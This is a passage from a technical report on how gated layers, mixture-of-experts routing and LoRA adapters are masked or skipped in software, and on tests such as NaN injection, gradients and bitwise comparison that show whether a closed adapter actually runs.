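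*FBS* (Wang, 2026) combines a straight-through estimator with a soft mixture of the computed and skipped versions of a layer. Its gate is the probability of skipping the layer, so a high value closes the layer. In the first training stage, the model learns these probabilities without skipping anything, while the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Hardening the gate can raise or lower a layer's weight. With a threshold of 0.7, a layer with a skip probability of 0.6 runs at full strength, whereas a soft mixture would give it a weight of 40%. If the skip probability is 0.8, hardening lowers the layer's weight from 20% to zero.

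### A clamped gate for the middle layers

A clamped gate can reach an exact zero during training without a straight-through estimate. In *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, Lawson and Aitchison (2025) built such a gate to let a model bypass its middle layers on easy tokens. They chose these layers because earlier studies found that removing or swapping them does less damage than changing layers near either end.

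Each layer l in the first half of the model computes a non-negative score from the token's vector x_l. The scores add up from layer to layer, and a high total closes the gate:

s_l = max(0, w_l·x_l + b_l)

S_l = s_0 + s_1 + … + s_l

g_l = 1 − clamp(S_l, 0, 1)

Suppose a model has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and the first four scores for a token are 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running totals are 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2, so the gates are 1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0. The total can't fall, so layers 4 and 5 are closed as well. The second half mirrors the first, which closes layers 6 to 8 and sets the gates of layers 9, 10 and 11 to 0.2, 0.7 and 1. For this token, six layers have a gate of exactly zero and four are attenuated.

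While the total is between 0 and 1, the gate has an ordinary gradient. Above 1 the gate is flat, so a closed gate gives no gradient for that token. Other tokens with partly open gates still train the same parameters w_l and b_l.

When the model was trained only to reduce prediction error, the gates stayed open, because using more layers improves the predictions. Lawson and Aitchison therefore added a penalty that pushes the average gate value in each layer towards a target. The penalty also has a target for the variance, which they set to p(1 − p) for an average of p. Gate values between 0 and 1 that average p have this variance only if each is exactly 0 or 1, so the variance target pushes the gates towards those two values.

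The same gate also controls how much later tokens attend to a closed token. The model multiplies that token's attention weight by its gate value before rescaling the weights to sum to 1. The program does this by adding the logarithm of the gate value to the token's match score. Because the logarithm of zero is −∞, Lawson and Aitchison replace any gate value below 0.000001 with 0.000001 in this step. A gate value of zero therefore masks the token's own update exactly but only reduces its influence on later tokens. A match score 13.8 above another token's, before the logarithm is added, would cancel the reduction.

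Lawson and Aitchison trained 12-layer gated models on about 10 billion tokens of web text and compared them with ordinary dense models of 2 to 12 layers. As they forced more gates to close, the estimated computation fell, but the predictions were no better than those of a dense model with fewer layers and the same estimated computation. The estimate also favours the gated models because it assumes that every zero avoids all the associated computation, whereas the actual computation was similar to that of the dense models. They suggest that the design may be worthwhile only in much larger models, where the middle layers could be more redundant.

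## How software runs a component whose gate is closed

Lawson and Aitchison's gates produced exact zeros but saved little computation in practice. A zero saves work only if the program checks the gate before it runs the component. Many programs apply the gate afterwards, usually because that suits the hardware.

### Multiply, select or branch

A programmer can implement a closed gate in the toy layer y = Wx + g·BAx in three ways. In the code below, `@` means matrix multiplication, and `where(c, p, q)` returns p if c is true and q otherwise.

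Multiply:

```
delta = B @ (A @ x)
y = W @ x + g * delta
```

Select:

```
delta = B @ (A @ x)
y = where(g > 0, W @ x + g * delta, W @ x)
```

Branch:

```
y = W @ x
if g > 0:
    y = y + g * (B @ (A @ x))
```

At g = 0, the multiplying and selecting programs mask the adapter, and the branching program skips it.

Multiplying and selecting give different results if the adapter produces an invalid number. In computer arithmetic, zero times infinity is not zero, so a closed gate that multiplies can let a faulty value through, while one that selects discards it.

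### Batches and fixed shapes

A server usually processes several requests together, because one large matrix multiplication is faster than many small ones. Suppose the hospital's server puts a doctor's request and the receptionist's request in the same batch. The input is a matrix with one row for each person, and the gate is 1 for the doctor and 0 for the receptionist. The program can't skip the adapter for the whole matrix, since the doctor's row needs it. It can run the adapter on both rows and mask the receptionist's result, or it can pick out the doctor's row, run the adapter on it alone and put the result back.

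Picking out only the rows with open gates saves arithmetic, but the number of those rows changes from batch to batch. Compilers for GPUs and similar chips plan memory and operations in advance, which is easier when every array has a known size. Masking keeps the operations and array sizes the same whatever the gates are.

Hugging Face's *Experts backends*, a documentation page for the Transformers library, shows how a changing workload can limit optimization. The library has several interchangeable implementations for running experts. The simplest loops over the experts selected for the tokens. Because that list depends on the data, the compiler can't turn the whole model into one graph. Another implementation groups the tokens by expert. It compiles fully but doesn't work with CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the machine can replay without launching each one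 separately.

A framework may turn a branch that a programmer wrote into a selection. In JAX, a numerical computing library from Google, the function `cond` takes a condition and two branches and normally executes only one of the branches. The function `select` takes two results and picks one, which generally requires computing both, according to the JAX documentation.

A third function, `vmap`, takes code written for a single example and makes it process a whole batch. If the batch contains a separate condition for each example, `vmap` converts `cond` into `select`:

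```
def layer(x, allowed):
    return cond(allowed, with_adapter, without_adapter, x)

layer(x, allowed)                 # one decision: a branch
vmap(layer)(many_x, many_allowed) # many decisions: a selection
```

This function skips the adapter when it runs on the receptionist's request alone, but if a server batches her request with the doctor's, it computes the adapter for her and discards the result. Her answer is the same either way, so a test that compares answers won't reveal the change. The documented conversion applies to a batch of conditions, so an operator can keep the branch by batching authorized and unauthorized requests separately and making one decision per batch.

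The source code doesn't settle whether a closed branch runs. The JAX documentation qualifies its description of `cond` with "up to compiler rewrites and optimizations", and the compiler may also remove unneeded work from a `select`. JAX always traces both branches of a `cond`, running their Python code with placeholder values to record the operations. A print statement in the closed branch can therefore print during tracing, even if the compiled program never executes that branch.

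For more than two branches, JAX provides `switch`, which chooses a branch by number and is converted in the same way under `vmap`. If the number is out of range, `switch` uses the nearest valid one instead of raising an error. Suppose a service numbers its branches 0 for no adapter, 1 for a public adapter and 2 for the patient-records adapter. A faulty lookup that returns 7 would run the patient-records adapter. An operator who uses `switch` for access control needs to check the number before passing it to the function.

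### One model, several ways to run its experts

MaxText, a JAX library for language models, contains both masking and skipping code for experts in a single file, Google's *Source code for maxtext.layers.moe*. A setting decides which function runs. With no limit on how many tokens an expert can take, the function `dense_matmul` works like this:

```
for every token t and every expert e:
    out[t, e] = expert_e(x[t])
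weights = all zeros
for every token t and each expert e it selected:
    weights[t, e] = router weight
y[t] = sum over all e of weights[t, e] * out[t, e]
```

Every expert processes every token, and the final sum multiplies the results of unselected experts by zero. According to the comments in the file, DeepSeek has 256 experts and selects 8 per token, so for a model like this, this path does 32 times the expert arithmetic that the selection requires.

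The function `sparse_matmul` skips the unselected experts:

```
make one copy of each token for each expert it selected
sort the copies by expert
run each expert on its own group of copies
put the results back in order, weight them and add them
```

This path can skip experts and still use fixed array sizes, because top-k routing always selects the same number of experts per token. A thousand tokens with 8 experts each always make 8,000 copies, and only the number assigned to each expert changes. With an access gate, the total can vary, since one batch may contain no authorized requests and the next may contain only authorized ones.

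The regularity also disappears when the experts are spread over several devices, because one device may receive far more copies than another. The Google code then reserves a buffer for the worst case, which for DeepSeek can reach 32 times the size needed if the copies were evenly balanced. An operator can set a smaller buffer, but some tokens may then not be processed by all of their selected experts.

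`dense_matmul` also has a mode in which each expert gets a buffer with a fixed number of slots. With DeepSeek's numbers, a text of 1,024 tokens produces 8,192 selections, and each expert gets 32 slots at the basic setting. If only five tokens select an expert, the other 27 slots hold zeros, and the expert's matrices multiply them anyway. An expert that no token selects still runs, with a buffer full of zeros as its input.

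Popular experts can have too few slots for the tokens that select them. If 40 tokens select an expert with 32 slots, the last eight continue without that expert's contribution. A log of the router's decisions would therefore list some experts for tokens they never processed, and leave out experts that ran on empty slots.

Even the sparse path can involve reading the parameters of unselected experts. For Gemma 4 models, the code multiplies every expert's output matrix by a learned scale before it chooses a path. Unless the compiler rearranges the work, this step uses unselected experts' parameters during the same forward pass, although those experts never process the token. An operator who promises that nothing reads a restricted expert's parameters has to rule out such preparatory steps too.

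In one configuration for compressed models, the sparse path first calls `dense_matmul`. According to a comment in the code, this call happens only during tracing, to create the compressed weights, and does nothing in the compiled program. A reader who searched the code for function calls could wrongly conclude that the model runs every expert on every token.

The programs that Hugging Face describes for its Transformers library all apply only the selected experts to each token. `batched_mm` copies the selected experts' parameters for each token, which uses more memory but is fast for small inputs. `grouped_mm` sorts the tokens, much as MaxText's sparse path does. On a GPU, a model set to `grouped_mm` automatically switches to `batched_mm` once it has processed the prompt and starts generating text. Users can also change the program while the model is loaded.

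DeepSeek-V3 is one of the examples on the Hugging Face page, and MaxText has special routing code for the same family. So a DeepSeek model with the same published weights and router can skip its unselected experts in Transformers and mask them in MaxText. The two outputs would agree apart from small rounding differences. Whether a mixture-of-experts model skips its unselected experts depends on the library and its settings as well as on the published model.

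Other libraries offer other options. VeOmni's *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading* explains how this training framework replaces the expert code of Qwen3 models with a call to its own program. A setting selects that program when the software builds the model. The documentation of Megatron Core, an NVIDIA training library, lists two versions of the expert layer: a grouped one, which receives tokens already sorted by expert, and one that uses a sequence of separate feed-forward networks. EasyDeL has "fused", "standard" and "dense" methods, and automatically switches from fused to standard for some ways of dividing work between devices.

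The word "dense" doesn't reliably indicate which experts a program runs. In MaxText's unlimited mode, it means every expert processes every token. EasyDeL's documentation describes its dense method as using matrix multiplications for each token, which could also describe a program that fetches only the selected experts.

### Adapters in a server

An adapter's gate is usually set once per request and stays fixed for all of that request's tokens. The table shows how common methods of serving a LoRA adapter handle a request that should not use it.

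| Serving method | Work with the adapter's A and B | State for this request |
|---|---|---|
| Merged into W | none separately, but W already contains BA | fully active |
| Turned off by a switch before the adapter runs | none | skipped |
| Scale set to zero | all of it | masked |
| Mixed batch, adapter runs on all rows and a mask removes some results | all of it | masked |
| Mixed batch, rows grouped by adapter | none for this row | skipped |
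| Mixed batch, row assigned an adapter made of zeros | none, but the zeros take the same work | skipped |

PEFT, a widely used adapter library, supports several of these methods. When a user disables its LoRA adapters, each layer uses only the original weight matrix. When a user instead sets an adapter's scale to zero, the layer still multiplies by the adapter's matrices A and B, then multiplies the result by zero. Both settings remove the adapter's effect on the output, but only disabling the adapter skips its computation.

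For mixed batches, PEFT accepts a list with one adapter name for each row. It groups the rows by name, runs each adapter only on its own rows, and runs no adapter on rows marked for the base model. This is similar to how tokens are sorted by expert. Serving engines such as vLLM group rows similarly, using custom GPU code.

Skipping an adapter usually saves time, but not in the last row of the table. A server with fixed array sizes may give the receptionist's request a dummy adapter, in which A and B contain only zeros. The computer then does as much arithmetic for her request as for the doctor's, but none of it uses the patient-records adapter. Someone judging by speed alone would wrongly conclude that the patient-records adapter had not been skipped.

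A merged adapter can't be closed for one row of a batch, because all rows use the same W. Subtracting BA also may not restore the original matrix exactly. Suppose an entry of W is 1 and the matching entry of BA is 0.003, both stored in bfloat16. Their sum, 1.003, rounds back to 1, because the next larger number bfloat16 can store is about 1.008. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.996, so the adapter still affects the entry after it has been subtracted. An operator who needs the exact original model should load a saved copy of W.

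### A block that runs in part

A branch can also surround only some of a component's operations. AMOR, a model from Zheng and Shani's *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026), has three gated attention blocks after a recurrent network. The recurrent network carries a fixed-size summary from token to token, so it needs no growing cache, but it can't store every detail of a long text. The attention blocks are meant to help where the recurrent network is unsure of the next token.

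Each block measures this uncertainty as normalized entropy,

H = −(1/log V) · Σ p_v log p_v,

where p_v is the predicted probability of token v and V is the size of the vocabulary. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it considers all tokens equally likely. The gate g is 1 if H exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. During training, the threshold follows a running average of the median entropy plus a fifth of the standard deviation, and it stays fixed afterwards. The block updates the hidden vector h as

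h_next = h + g · α · a,

where a is the attention result and α holds a learned scale for each entry.

During training, AMOR computes the attention result for every token and multiplies it by g, so a closed gate masks it. Zheng and Shani chose this because fast GPU code exists for ordinary attention, while picking out the open tokens would require slower code. When the trained model generates text, it branches instead. Leaving out the step that encodes positions, each block does the following:

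```
k = W_K @ x
v = W_V @ x
add k and v to the cache
if g == 1:
    q = W_Q @ x
    a = W_O @ attention(q, cache)
    h = h + alpha * a
```

In exact arithmetic, the masked and branching versions give the same result. For a token with a closed gate, the branching version skips W_Q, the attention step and W_O, so the token doesn't attend to earlier ones. It still applies W_K and W_V, because a later token with an open gate can attend to this one only if the cache contains this token's key and value. Closing the gate therefore saves no cache memory.

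When a token's gate is closed, the software skips W_Q but still applies W_K, so the attention block is only partly skipped.

The gate itself takes a lot of computation, because its entropy calculation requires a score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. For a vector of D entries and a text of L tokens, a closed gate saves 4DL + 4D² arithmetic operations per token in each block, while computing the gate requires 2VD. The largest AMOR models have about 1.5 billion parameters, with D = 2,048 and V = 128,256. At 3,072 tokens of text, closing a gate saves about 42 million operations. If 60% of the gates are closed, the average saving is 25 million operations per token, but computing the gate requires 525 million. According to Zheng and Shani, the savings equal the computation the gate requires at about 105,000 tokens if 40% of the gates are open.

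They therefore trained a small network to estimate the entropy directly from the hidden vector. The network needs about 2.1 million operations, roughly 250 times fewer than the full calculation. In the largest models, replacing the original gate changed the average score on each group of tests by at most 0.13 percentage points. The estimate can open or close a gate that the exact entropy would not, but most of the effects on accuracy appear to be small or to cancel out.

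How much AMOR skips also depends on the text. When the largest models read a text, the gates were open for 37–43% of tokens in educational web pages, 64–69% in books and 97–99% in computer code. The training target was about 40%. On computer code, the gate saved almost no computation, although the program contained the same branch.

### Skipping a layer and copying its cache

*GateSkip*, a method from Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, avoids computing keys and values for skipped tokens. It adds a gate to each attention and feed-forward block of an existing model:

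h_next = h + o ⊙ σ(W_G h + b).

Here o is the block's output, W_G and b are the gate's parameters, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The gate starts almost fully open, with b = 5 and σ(5) ≈ 0.993, and a training penalty pushes it towards zero. The gate multiplies the block's output but depends only on the input h, so the program can compute the gate first and then decide whether to run the block.

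To decide which tokens to skip, the software averages the gate's entries into one score per token and ranks the tokens in the batch by score. With a budget of 75%, it skips roughly the lowest quarter. A skipped token's hidden vector stays unchanged, and the software fills the token's place in this layer's cache with the key and value from the layer below.

When GateSkip fully skips an attention block for a token, none of the block's four attention matrices processes that token. Later tokens can still attend to it, but they read a key and value that a lower layer's matrices produced. AMOR instead computes a key and value for every token so that later tokens read the correct ones. GateSkip avoids this computation.

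Because of the ranking, whether a token is skipped depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. With a budget of 75%, the method's formula gives a cut-off of 0.55, so the software skips the token with 0.4. If the other three scores were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.35, the cut-off would be 0.25, and the same token would run. The same request may therefore skip different blocks when it is batched with different requests. This may be acceptable for saving computation, but an access gate should not depend on what other users send.

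Unlike AMOR's branch, GateSkip also turns a soft gate into an on/off one when it skips, so later layers receive different values than they would without skipping. Laitenberger and colleagues prepare the model for this by lowering the budget from 100% to 80% during training.

The paper reports saving up to 15% of the computation on long reasoning tasks while keeping more than 90% of the baseline accuracy. In its averaged results for Llama-3.2-1B, this holds if the baseline is the gated model without skipping, which scored 23.5%. Skipping lowered that score to 22.1% at 15% savings. The ordinary model scored 31.0%, so the gated model with skipping reached only about 71% of that accuracy. Using the gates to choose which tokens to skip still worked far better than choosing them at random, which gave 1.7% at the same savings.

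### Neurons that turn out to be zero

Single neurons in a feed-forward block can also act as closed gates. In its simplest form, the block computes

y = W₂ · max(0, W₁x).

Each neuron has one row of W₁ and the matching column of W₂. If the row gives a negative number for an input, the neuron's activation is zero and its column adds nothing to the output.

Suppose x = (1, 2) and the block has two neurons, with the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) in W₁ and the columns (2, 0) and (0, 1) in W₂. Multiplying the rows by x gives −1 and 3, so the activations are 0 and 3, and the output is 0·(2, 0) + 3·(0, 1) = (0, 3). A program can skip the column (2, 0) because its activation is 0, but it must first multiply the row (1, −1) by x to compute that activation, so it saves work only with W₂.

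Multiplying by all of W₁ limits the savings even when most neurons are inactive. With vectors of 1,000 entries and 4,000 neurons, each matrix takes 4 million multiplications. If 90% of the activations are zero, W₂ needs only 0.4 million, but W₁ still needs all 4 million. The total falls from 8 million to 4.4 million, a saving of 45%.

Many current models use three matrices in each feed-forward block. In the Google code, two matrices process the input, an activation function changes one of the results, and the program multiplies the two results together before applying the third matrix. If the activation function produces exact zeros, a program can compute that result first and skip the corresponding parts of the other two matrices. In the same example, this would reduce the total from 12 million multiplications to 4.8 million. MaxText's code instead applies both input matrices in full before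 combining the results. Many models also use smooth activation functions that rarely give an exact zero, so dropping their small values changes the output.

To save work with W₁ too, some systems train a small predictor to predict from x which neurons will be active, and the program uses only those neurons' rows and columns. Wrongly marking an inactive neuron as active adds a little unnecessary work, but missing an active neuron changes the output. In the small example, missing the second neuron would turn (0, 3) into (0, 0), and the program could detect the mistake only by computing the row it had skipped.

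## Tests that change weights, gates or activations

If the source code doesn't settle whether a closed adapter runs, an engineer with a copy of the model can learn more by changing the adapter's weights, gate or output, running the same input again and checking what else changes.

The toy layer, y = Wx + g·BAx, shows what to expect from each test. As before, x = Wx = (1, 2), A = (1, −1), B = (2, 0), and the answer is the second coordinate of y. The gate g is 1 for the disregarded adapter, 0.05 for the attenuated one, and 0 for the masked and skipped ones. Either the multiplying program or the selecting program can do the masking, and some tests distinguish between them.

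The engineer should force the gate open before running any test with it closed. At g = 1 the layer should give (−1, 2), and editing A or B should change that result. If it doesn't change, her edits aren't reaching the program, which may be using a merged matrix or a second copy of the weights. Forcing the gate open also distinguishes a skipped adapter, which starts to work, from an absent one, which causes an error or leaves y at (1, 2). Some servers load an adapter from disk when a request needs it, so she should move the file away before opening the gate.

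### Replacing the weights with other numbers

Suppose the engineer replaces B = (2, 0) with (6, 4), which changes the adapter's result to (−6, −4). Then y changes from (−1, 2) to (−5, −2) at g = 1, and from (0.9, 2) to (0.7, 1.8) at g = 0.05. If the adapter is masked or skipped, y stays at (1, 2). An absent adapter has no weights to replace.

A change in y therefore shows that the adapter's parameters influence the layer. The answer is less reliable because it can stay the same when y changes. If the engineer had chosen (6, 0) instead, the disregarded adapter would have moved y to (−5, 2) and left the answer at 2. In a language model, she should compare the hidden vectors just after the component, because the chosen token often stays the same when those vectors change.

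An unlucky replacement can also hide an adapter that runs. If A becomes (−3, 1), Ax is still −1 for this input, so the output doesn't change at any gate setting. Random values in a large matrix almost never leave Ax unchanged, but bfloat16 rounding can still hide the effect of the replacement when the gate is nearly closed. Larger replacement values make the test more sensitive, but a small enough gate value can hide the effect of any finite replacement.

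An engineer testing a component has to keep everything else fixed. To test an expert, she should replace its weights but not the router's, since a changed router may select different experts. She also has to clear the key-value cache and process the whole text with the gate closed.

### Replacing the weights with NaN

Computers use a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for undefined results such as 0/0. Under IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, a sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN, even 0 · NaN.

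Let the engineer fill A with NaN. Then Ax is NaN, and BAx is (NaN, NaN), because the zero in B doesn't stop it. With the gate closed, the three programs now behave differently:

| Program at g = 0 | y |
|---|---|
| Multiply | (NaN, NaN) |
| Select | (1, 2) |
| Branch | (1, 2) |

The multiplying program computes 1 + 0 · NaN and 2 + 0 · NaN, which are both NaN, so the test reveals a multiplication by zero that no finite replacement could. It also reveals an attenuated adapter whose effect bfloat16 rounds away, because 0.0003 · NaN is NaN too. Even the disregarded adapter shows up in the answer. In a language model, the engineer should check the token scores, because software may pick a token even when every score is NaN.

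*NaN-Propagation* (Sharpe, 2025) describes the technique for programs in general, as a way to trace which inputs affect which outputs. Sharpe tried it on a model of an aircraft wing's weight, with 38 inputs and 37 outputs. The usual method, which changes each input slightly and measures the effect, missed dozens of dependencies that NaN propagation found.

The trace can produce false positives. The expression x − x is zero for every ordinary number but NaN when x is NaN, so the trace shows a dependency that doesn't exist. A masked adapter produces the same false positive, since y doesn't depend on its weights. This is useful here because the engineer wants to know whether the computation took place.

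Sharpe also suggests contaminating several inputs at once. An operator with 50 restricted adapters could fill all of them with NaN and run the receptionist's request. If the scores contain no NaN, no adapter's result entered them through an ordinary multiplication. Otherwise, the operator can test the adapters one by one.

Clean scores are weaker evidence than contaminated ones, since some software removes NaN along the way. According to PyTorch's *torch.addmm* page, this function computes

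beta · input + alpha · (mat1 @ mat2)

and ignores the input's contents, including any NaN, when beta is 0. A program could compute BAx in full, pass it in as the input and use the gate as beta. It would then return (1, 2) at g = 0, just like a program that had skipped the adapter. The result can even depend on whether the program is compiled. The commit message for PyTorch's *inductor*, the library's compiler, concerns `baddbmm`, a version of this function for batches. In ordinary mode it ignored the NaN, while the compiled version let it through until developers aligned the two.

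Compilers can also simplify 0 · x to 0, but only if they know during compilation that the gate is zero. This isn't valid when x is NaN, but *Should isnan be optimized out in fast-math mode?*, a discussion on the LLVM compiler project's forum, explains that it becomes valid under a setting that treats floating-point numbers as real numbers. The compiler may then also drop the adapter's matrix multiplications, because nothing uses their result, and the clean output correctly indicates a skipped adapter. But if those multiplications are in a separate library routine that the compiler leaves alone, the adapter still runs and the NaN disappears.

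Activation functions inside an expert can have the same effect, because some implementations of max(0, v) return 0 when v is NaN. The engineer can avoid this by putting the NaN in the expert's last matrix. Some number formats, including the integers that many compressed models use for their weights, have no NaN. Such a model usually multiplies the integers by a floating-point scale before using them, so she can set that scale to NaN instead.

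The test can also give false alarms. If earlier tokens passed through the contaminated adapter while its gate was open, their cached keys and values contain NaN. A later token that reads the cache then becomes NaN even though the program skipped the adapter for that token. The leak is real, but it comes through the cache. Sharpe also points out that in some libraries, such as CasADi, a selection lets NaN through from the unselected branch. In those libraries, the test would detect selection as well as multiplication.

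### Taking the derivative with respect to the gate

In the multiplying program, the derivative of the layer's output with respect to the gate is

dy/dg = BAx = (−2, 0).

It has this value at every gate setting, including g = 0. Even when a multiplying gate is closed, the change that opening it slightly would cause shows what the adapter computed.

Libraries such as PyTorch and JAX compute derivatives by automatic differentiation, which works backwards through the program's operations. At g = 0 the selecting program returns Wx, which doesn't contain g, so the derivative is zero. In the branching program, no path connects the gate's value to the output. PyTorch returns a gradient of zero for the selecting program, but for the branching program it returns no gradient or stops with an error. This difference can distinguish selection from skipping in PyTorch, but not in JAX, which returns zero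 for both.

The engineer can't replace automatic differentiation with a small change to the gate, because the change opens the gate and the branching program then runs an adapter it would otherwise have skipped. If she raises g from 0 to 0.001, all three programs give y = (0.998, 2) and a slope of (−2, 0).

In a language model, researchers usually differentiate a single number L, such as the score of one token. The chain rule gives

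dL/dg = (∂L/∂y) · BAx.

If L is the second coordinate of y, this is (0, 1) · (−2, 0) = 0, even though the adapter runs. A newly created LoRA adapter also gives zero, because B starts at zero. Sharpe's example of such a coincidence is x², whose slope at x = 0 is zero although the function depends on x. He argues that such coincidences become common near a design that someone has already optimized. A nonzero derivative is therefore strong evidence that the component ran, but a tester who gets zero needs to try more inputs and check every entry of y.

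Derivatives with respect to the component's weights are less informative. The derivative of y's first coordinate with respect to the first entry of B is g·Ax, which is zero whenever the gate is closed, even if the program computed everything. Huang and Singh use weight gradients to confirm that each of their private experts took part while training with the gate open. They required every expert to receive finite, nonzero gradients.

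Putting NaN in A and checking the derivative also distinguishes selection from skipping in JAX. The selecting program's output contains no NaN, but its derivative is NaN because the backward calculation multiplies the adapter's discarded result by zero. In the branching program, neither the output nor the derivative contains NaN.

All of this applies to the program as it runs while recording gradients. Serving software normally turns gradient recording off and may use different code. For example, AMOR masks its attention blocks during training but branches when it generates text, so anyone relying on a derivative from the training code would wrongly conclude that the deployed model computes its closed blocks in full.

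### Removing the weights from memory

A more direct way to distinguish selection from skipping is to delete A and B from a copy of the model and run a request with the gate closed. The multiplying and selecting programs stop with an error because both need Ax. The branching program never computes Ax, so it returns (1, 2). A model with no adapter would also finish the run, but it would have no A and B to delete.

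An error doesn't always mean the adapter would have run. A compiled function that receives all the weights as arguments may reject a missing one before executing anything. JAX traces both branches of a `cond`, so missing weights can cause an error in a branch that the compiled program would skip. Preparatory steps, such as rescaling every expert's output matrix in MaxText's code for Gemma 4, cause the same problem. The engineer should therefore check where the error occurred. On a CPU, she can also leave the arrays in place and have the operating system block access to their memory, so the program fails only when an instruction tries to read them.

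A run that finishes can also mislead, because the program may have a spare copy of the weights or may silently use zeros when it can't find them. Forcing the gate open settles this, since the adapter should then fail unless it is using the copy or zeros.

A test on the receptionist's request alone would also miss a branch that JAX's `vmap` turns into a selection for batches. The engineer can't add the doctor's request, since it needs the weights, but she can batch several denied requests and give each its own gate. This reproduces the conversion to selection but doesn't cover software that runs the adapter on all rows only when at least one row needs it. NaN weights are more useful for batches that mix the doctor's and receptionist's requests. The doctor's row becomes NaN, and the receptionist's row does too if the program multiplies her adapter result by zero.

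### Comparing outputs bit for bit

If a closed gate removes the adapter's effect completely, the model should produce exactly the same numbers as the base model. An engineer can check this without changing the weights. Disregarded adapters normally fail this test if the engineer compares hidden vectors, and attenuated ones fail unless rounding removes their contribution. Masked, skipped and absent adapters can all pass.

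Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, ran this comparison on a small model that reads images and text, Qwen3.5-0.8B. A LoRA adapter teaches the model to do long arithmetic on a drawn sheet of digits, one step at a time. An early version of the adapter lowered accuracy on an instruction-following test by 16.4 points, so Mohsenvand added a gate that the surrounding program sets:

y = xW + g · s · (xAᵀ)Bᵀ,

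where s is a fixed scale. The test covered 2,500 forward passes on 100 chat prompts, and 2,688 images of arithmetic steps. At g = 0, every token score, hidden vector and cached vector matched the base model's bit for bit. At g = 1, they all matched those of the same adapter without a gate.

The adapter still runs at g = 0. Mohsenvand states that the program evaluates the adapter's branches, so every forward pass includes computation for its 10.2 million parameters, 1.2% of the model. The outputs match because each branch contributes exactly zero, provided its result is finite. Under this report's definitions the adapter is masked, and matching outputs could not have shown that it was skipped.

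The bitwise comparison ran on a CPU, but users run Sketchpad on a laptop's GPU in 16-bit arithmetic. Mohsenvand compared the adapter with and without the gate on the GPU, and the correct token's lead over the highest-scoring alternative agreed to within 0.001. The agreement is close, but this was not a bitwise test of the closed gate.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* compares two ways of turning an adapter off. In "disabled" mode, the software adds no adapter to the model. In "zero-scale" mode, it loads the real adapter and sets its contribution to zero. The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B with 48 requests, repeated in three separate processes, which gave 144 pairs for each comparison:

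| Comparison | Pairs with identical output |
|---|---|
| Disabled and zero-scale | 144 of 144 |
| Enabled and disabled | 0 of 144 |
| Enabled and zero-scale | 0 of 144 |

The enabled adapter clearly affects the answers, and either setting restores the base model's text, which is what the study set out to check. The adapter is present in only one of the two settings, so matching text can't show which setting a server used. The comparison also doesn't show whether the software still multiplied by A and B in zero-scale mode. Because it covers generated text and not token scores, it could have missed small numerical differences.

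#### Differences without execution

Outputs can also differ when the adapter did not run, because floating-point addition rounds after each step and the order of the additions therefore matters. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding 0.0016 and then 0.0027 gives 1, because each number is too small on its own to change the rounded sum.

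A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and the GPU routine may divide that sum differently depending on how many rows are in the batch. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies this as the main reason language model services give varying answers even when they always pick the highest-scoring token. In its test, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With routines that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

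The receptionist's scores can therefore depend on whether the doctor's request is in the same batch, even if the server skips the adapter for her row. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes another cause of such variation, which is that the SGLang serving engine reuses cached computation when requests begin with the same text. In Huang and Singh's study, 99 of 100 transcripts on one benchmark differed between the public model and the model with its gate closed, although no private expert ran.

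Hardware and numerical precision can also change a model's output. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 configurations that varied the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size. In bfloat16, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, but in 32-bit arithmetic it didn't vary. Long chains of reasoning make the problem worse because one changed token early on can alter everything after it.

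A fair comparison needs the same hardware, software, batch and cache state in both runs. The engineer should first compare the base model with itself, since any difference there can't come from the adapter. Routines whose results don't depend on the batch size make this easier but run more slowly. In a test by Thinking Machines, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with an improved version of these routines and 26 seconds with the default ones.

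When the two runs can't share a setup, *DiFR* (2025) recommends comparing them statistically to allow for harmless numerical differences. But token scores moved by as much as 1.09 when Mohsenvand placed arithmetic steps in random batches, and a test that tolerates changes of that size would miss an attenuated adapter with a smaller effect.

### Changing a component's result

Interpretability researchers usually change a component's output while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged. In an ablation, they replace the output with zero or with its average over many inputs. Activation patching, which Thavarasa and Sukumar used on the dog-and-cat rule, replaces it with a value from another run.

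An ablation that sets BAx to zero before the gate acts moves the disregarded adapter's y from (−1, 2) to (1, 2) and the attenuated adapter's from (0.9, 2) to (1, 2). The masked adapter's y stays at (1, 2). Patching can use the adapter's result for another input, such as (3, 1), where Ax = 2 and the result is (4, 0). Copying this result into the original run gives y = (5, 2) at g = 1, (1.2, 2) at g = 0.05 and (1, 2) when the gate masks it. The branching program has no result to overwrite, so its output doesn't change either, and the engineer needs a record of the calls to tell this case from masking.

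It matters where a researcher makes the change. If she overwrites the vector after the gate, y changes in every state, including absent, because the overwrite itself adds something to the model.

Patching can show whether a later step could use what an ignored adapter wrote. Suppose another question about the same text makes the model read the first coordinate of y. Copying y = (−1, 2) from a run with the gate open into one with the gate closed then changes the answer from 1 to −1, which reveals the adapter's contribution where the first question didn't.

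Mohsenvand used a related intervention to find where Sketchpad's adapter settles on a digit. If μ_a is the average hidden vector for steps with output a, the intervention changes the hidden vector h to

h + μ_b − μ_a,

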